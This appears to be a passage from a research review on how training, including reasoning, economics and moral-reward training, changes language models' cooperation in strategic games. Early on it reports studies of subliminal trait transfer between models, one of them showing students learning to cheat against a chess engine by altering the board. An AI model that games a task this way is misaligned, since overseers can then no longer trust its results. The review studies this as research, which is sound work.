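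How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. A Qwen model normally named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them in 50.4 per cent of answers with the same system prompt, and in 12.9 per cent without a system prompt. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with low-rank methods such as LoRA. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's service, whose method is not public.

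Two newer studies extend the effect to traits and training methods that matter more for strategic behaviour. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can acquire complex habits, including cheating against a chess engine by altering the board. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports transfer through a judge's scores in GRPO, where the student learns only from its own answers and their scores. The researchers did not detect transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

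### A swap experiment for strategic games

None of these studies trains each base model on each set of training data and then tests the resulting models in games. Most of what this experiment needs already exists. *CoopShift* provides the games, and several of its model lineages have public base models and example answers.

In the simplest version, researchers would fine-tune two of those base models on each other's answers as well as their own. They would train all the weights and repeat each combination with several seeds. They would then add a preference or reward stage, swapping its data between the models in the same way, because a result found after supervised fine-tuning alone might not hold after the later stages of training.

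An experiment with two existing base models, such as those behind OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, would show whether play follows the base, but not which feature of the base is responsible. To test the pretraining text itself, researchers could take one partly trained model and finish pretraining two copies on different text, one with more writing about cooperation and the other with more about competition. This need not mean starting from scratch, since Tice and colleagues obtained most of their effect by changing only the last tenth of pretraining. The example answers should come from people or from a model unrelated to either base, to avoid subliminal transfer.

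The fine-tuned models should play against both fixed strategies and copies of themselves, with neutral action labels in random order. The researchers should compare response profiles in each game as well as cooperation rates.

The number of training runs would matter more than the number of matches. With two bases, two datasets and three seeds, each base has six models. If changing the seed typically moves a model's cooperation rate by 10 percentage points, the difference between the two bases' averages has a standard error of 10 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 6 points, and would have to exceed roughly 13 points to be statistically significant. Four bases and four datasets would take 48 models instead of 12, but would reduce that threshold to about 8 points for any two bases. The extra bases would also show whether one unusual base was responsible for the result.

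## Effects of reasoning training and economics training on play

Comparing a model's play before and after further training can show that a kind of training produces a tendency, but not that it produced the same tendency in a commercial model. For example, even if training on economics problems made an open model defect as often as GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Nano's defection could have a different cause.

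Developers train *reasoning models* to work through a problem at length before answering, usually with reinforcement learning on questions that have checkable answers. In some experiments, these models cooperated much less than ordinary ones. But most of the comparisons were between separately trained models, and switching on extended thinking within a single model has had much smaller effects.

### Reasoning models in single-round games

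*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models, with one model in each pair using reasoning and the other not, and ran every game 100 times per model. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who receives 200. In the public goods game, each of four players can contribute 100 points, and the experimenter doubles the pool. The prompts named no objective, so a model could reasonably aim for its own points, the group's points or some mixture.

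The table shows how often each model cooperated and what share of its points it gave away in the dictator game. The version without reasoning comes first.

| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
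| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

Only the last row compares a model with itself, and there cooperation fell by 4 and 6 points. The other rows compare separately released models. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share their training data and algorithms because they came out within months of each other, but o1 may differ from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning training. A lack of reasoning training also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since DeepSeek V3 cooperated less than o1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

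In another experiment, Li and Shirado changed only the prompt. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time in the public goods game when it answered directly, and 33 per cent when it first had to write 15 reasoning steps. Five or six steps were enough to cause most of this drop. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut its cooperation by more than half.

GPT-4o's weights were the same throughout, so written reasoning can lower cooperation without new training. The reasoning may change the model's objective. In one example, GPT-4o's five reasoning steps ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest, although the prompt had not mentioned self-interest. The request to reflect could also suggest that the first answer was wrong. Asking for a second answer without asking for reflection would test this.

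How often a model contributed also depended on its partners. When groups of four played ten rounds, all-o1 groups contributed about 20 per cent of the time, while all-GPT-4o groups nearly always contributed. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on and o1 contributed more. Cooperation in the mixed groups began at 57.5 per cent and ended below 50 per cent.

### More reasoning effort in a game with punishment

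*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game with seven copies of one model. In each of 15 rounds, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. The game increased each group's contributions by 60 per cent and divided the total equally among its members.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Runs |
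|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 5 |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every ordinary one, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI. When o3-mini was run at three effort settings, its average contributions rose with effort, which suggests the opposite. The high setting had only one run, but the low and medium settings had five each.

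The threat of punishment could explain part of that rise. At low effort, o3-mini joined the group with rewards and punishments 43 per cent of the time, and at medium effort it always did. A player that thinks further ahead may cooperate more because contributing avoids punishment.

The ranking of ordinary models also depends on the game. Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than any other model here but cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time in Affonso's ten cooperation games.

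### Switching thinking on

Affonso's data include two models that played both with and without extended thinking, as well as DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Each cell lists the result without extended thinking first.

| Pair | Cooperation rate | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8%, 39.3% | 68.5%, 67.9% | 5.1%, 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5%, 26.5% | 54.0%, 50.1% | 11.1%, 6.6% |
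| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 31.0%, 36.6% | 54.8%, 50.7% | 8.8%, 22.8% |

Thinking barely changed how often Haiku and Gemini cooperated. Based on the spread between matches, the data rule out a fall much larger than five points in either model. But thinking improved their scores in the games of strategic depth, so they became better at anticipating other players.

This seems to conflict with the large drops that Li and Shirado found, but the experiments differ in important ways. Most of Affonso's games were repeated, so early cooperation could bring gains in later rounds, whereas Li and Shirado compared the pairs in single rounds. Affonso also collected written reasoning from the standard versions. If they wrote it before choosing, extended thinking may have added little. In Li and Shirado's experiments, by contrast, GPT-4o answered in under two seconds on average, while o1 took 26 seconds.

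Comparing Haiku's play with thinking on and off also doesn't test the effect of reasoning training, because both settings use the same weights. Haiku might have become less cooperative during that training and then played the same way whether or not it thought at length.

Comparing DeepSeek's R1 and V3 comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning training, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1 cooperated less than V3 in Li and Shirado's games but more in Affonso's. The increase in Affonso's games came entirely from rounds after the opponent had defected, where R1 cooperated more than twice as often as V3.

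Reasoning training also had no consistent effect in the open model lineages that Liu and colleagues tested. Mathematics training barely changed Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation, while GRPO nearly ended DeepSeekMath's contributions in the public goods game. The effect probably depends on the starting model, the training data and the game.

### Better calculation or different preferences

A reasoning model might contribute less because it works out that contributing costs it points, or because its training changed how much weight it gives to the other players' points. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a contribution costs the contributor 50 points and gives the other three players 150 between them. If a player values each point that others earn at *w* of its own points, contributing is worthwhile when

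150*w* > 50, that is, when *w* > 1/3.

In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 100 points and the partner gains 200, so cooperating is worthwhile only if *w* is above 1/2. A small drop in *w* could turn a player that nearly always cooperates into one that nearly always defects. But the same switch could occur with no change in *w* if the player had previously overlooked the loss, and the cooperation rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

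There is good evidence that reasoning models calculate further ahead than ordinary ones. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) had three ordinary and three reasoning models play games such as the beauty contest, where everyone tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. A player who reasons *k* steps ahead guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*, so researchers can estimate the number of steps from the guesses. In the standard version of the game, the reasoning models thought at least one to two steps further on average. All six models had answered questions about the rules correctly and chosen a suitable reply when told what the others would do, so the ordinary models understood the game but reasoned fewer steps ahead.

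The comparison again used separately trained models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking. Players in a beauty contest also don't have to choose between their own interests and the group's, so their play provides little evidence about their preferences.

The dictator game is more informative because it requires almost no calculation. The reasoning version gave less in all four of Li and Shirado's model pairs, by 8 to 21 percentage points. Better arithmetic can hardly explain this, so reasoning must also have affected how the models weighed the other player's share or how they interpreted the task.

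The reasoning models didn't become purely selfish, however. They still gave away 28 to 42 per cent of their points, while a selfish player would keep everything. In another game, a model could give up 6 points to make another player lose 30, if that player had just taken points from someone else. A player interested only in its own points would never do this. DeepSeek R1 did it every time, although it never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game.

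Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning methods may lead models to treat games as zero-sum because some of the ideas behind these methods come from poker programs. This is speculative, and it would not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated nearly as often with thinking as without it. A more direct test would be to instruct the ordinary and reasoning versions to maximise the group's total. If o1 then always contributed, its low contribution rate without that instruction would reflect the objective it adopts by default. If it still kept its points, it would be more likely that it had failed to work out what helps the group.

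### Predicting people in economic games

Training that makes a model reason more like a textbook player may also make it worse at predicting what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using records from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments, including public goods games and repeated two-player games. They measured how much probability a base model and its later versions gave to each choice a person made.

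The later versions nearly always predicted people less well. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These gaps are small, but they appeared in every type of experiment. Among instruction-trained Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The gaps were largest in reasoning tasks and experiments on language, not in economic games.

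Worse predictions could come from overestimating cooperation or underestimating it. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o's cooperation rate was 95 per cent and o1's was 16 per cent, compared with a human average of about 37 per cent, although the payoffs differ between studies.

Post-training can also improve a model's predictions of human behaviour. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices, and on tasks that were not in its training data it predicted people better than its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The effect of post-training on these predictions therefore depends on what the training rewards or gives the model to imitate.

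### Training on economics problems

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Recon on economics problems and then tested it in games. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning from R1. They first fine-tuned it on 868 worked solutions from a larger model, keeping only those with the right answer. They then trained it with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on 1,800 questions, with a reward of 5 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one, and lower scores for answers in the wrong format.

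On 300 new economics questions, the model's score rose from 48.3 per cent to 59.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 63.0 per cent after GRPO. (The paper also gives the final result as 186 correct answers, which would be 62.0 per cent.) The gain from supervised fine-tuning is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the further gain from GRPO is at most ten questions and could be.

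Each version also played ten games against itself, 20 times per game. Zhou and colleagues counted how often the two players reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing only its own choice.

| Game | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Wait-Go | 25% | 70% | 65% |
| Hot-Cold | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Stag hunt | 50% | 45% | 60% |
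| Duopolistic competition | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Trigame | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of all ten games | 59.0% | 62.5% | 68.5% |

The average rose by 9.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 17 if the plays are independent. Wait-Go and Hot-Cold account for 7 of those points. The other eight games contributed only 2.5, and equilibrium play became less common in two of them.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training gave their model, Recon, a general tendency to seek equilibria. The games were new to Recon, but its training had covered the ideas needed to solve them. About 1,150 of the 1,800 training questions concerned game theory, including 250 on backward induction and 100 on finding equilibria in payoff tables. Recon learned to solve such written problems and could then apply some of the same methods in play. The skill did transfer, but this is a narrower transfer than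 one from economics in general to strategic behaviour.

The experiment also had no comparison model that received the same amount of extra training on another subject, such as mathematics. Without one, it is unclear whether the economics content mattered or whether more practice at careful reasoning would have produced the same improvement. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much the result varies.

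Equilibrium play doesn't measure cooperation either. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is mutual defection, the model could hardly have become less cooperative through training. The stag hunt has two equilibria: both players hunt a stag together, which is best for both, or both hunt hares. The increase in equilibrium play from 50 to 60 per cent therefore doesn't show whether the players became more or less willing to rely on each other.

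Recon also played ten other games against GPT-4o Mini and had a win rate of 56 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the starting model. With ten plays per game, this difference could easily be chance. The results fit an improvement in calculation better than a change in preference, because the reward depended only on correct answers and the clearest gains were in games where the starting model often missed the equilibrium.

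### Training with moral rewards

Researchers can also change the objective directly. Suppose a model plays a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and its training reward is the sum of both players' points, as a utilitarian might want. Cooperating then earns a reward of 6 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while defecting earns 5 and 2. Cooperation becomes the dominant action, so a model that calculates perfectly should cooperate every time.

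Tennant and colleagues trained language models in games with moral rewards, according to *MoralReason* (2025). Some rewards were utilitarian and others were deontological, meaning they depended on whether an action followed a moral rule. The trained behaviour carried over to similar games. *MoralReason* questions how general this result is, because the training was long and the test games closely resembled the training games.

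Moral training can also make a model easier to exploit, as *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work. The utilitarian reward above favours cooperating even with an opponent that always defects, because the two players then earn a total of 5 points instead of 2, but the opponent gets all 5. A deontological reward that only penalised defecting against a cooperator would let the model protect itself by defecting in return.

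Supervised fine-tuning offers another way to change a preference while keeping the problem the same. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a method for training GPT-4o on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players move one after the other. The researchers computed the best decisions for two kinds of player and used them as example answers. One player, *homo economicus*, considers only its own payoff. The other, *homo moralis*, also considers what it would earn if everyone acted as it does. With a weight of κ on that second consideration, its utility is

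(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player made the same choice.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 4κ, so cooperating is better when κ is above 1/2. Against a defector, the threshold is 1/3. Two models trained on the two sets of answers would start from the same weights and be trained on the same game, so comparing them can isolate the effect of a preference much better than comparing GPT-4o with o1.

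It is harder to tell whether a model has learned a preference or only a habit of choosing the cooperative option. This is also unclear for the Mistral model that Liu and colleagues trained on written rationales.

The volunteer's dilemma could distinguish between the two explanations, because each extra volunteer lowers the group's total. A model trained to maximise that total should volunteer when nobody else will and hold back when someone already has. A model that had only learned to cooperate would volunteer in both cases.
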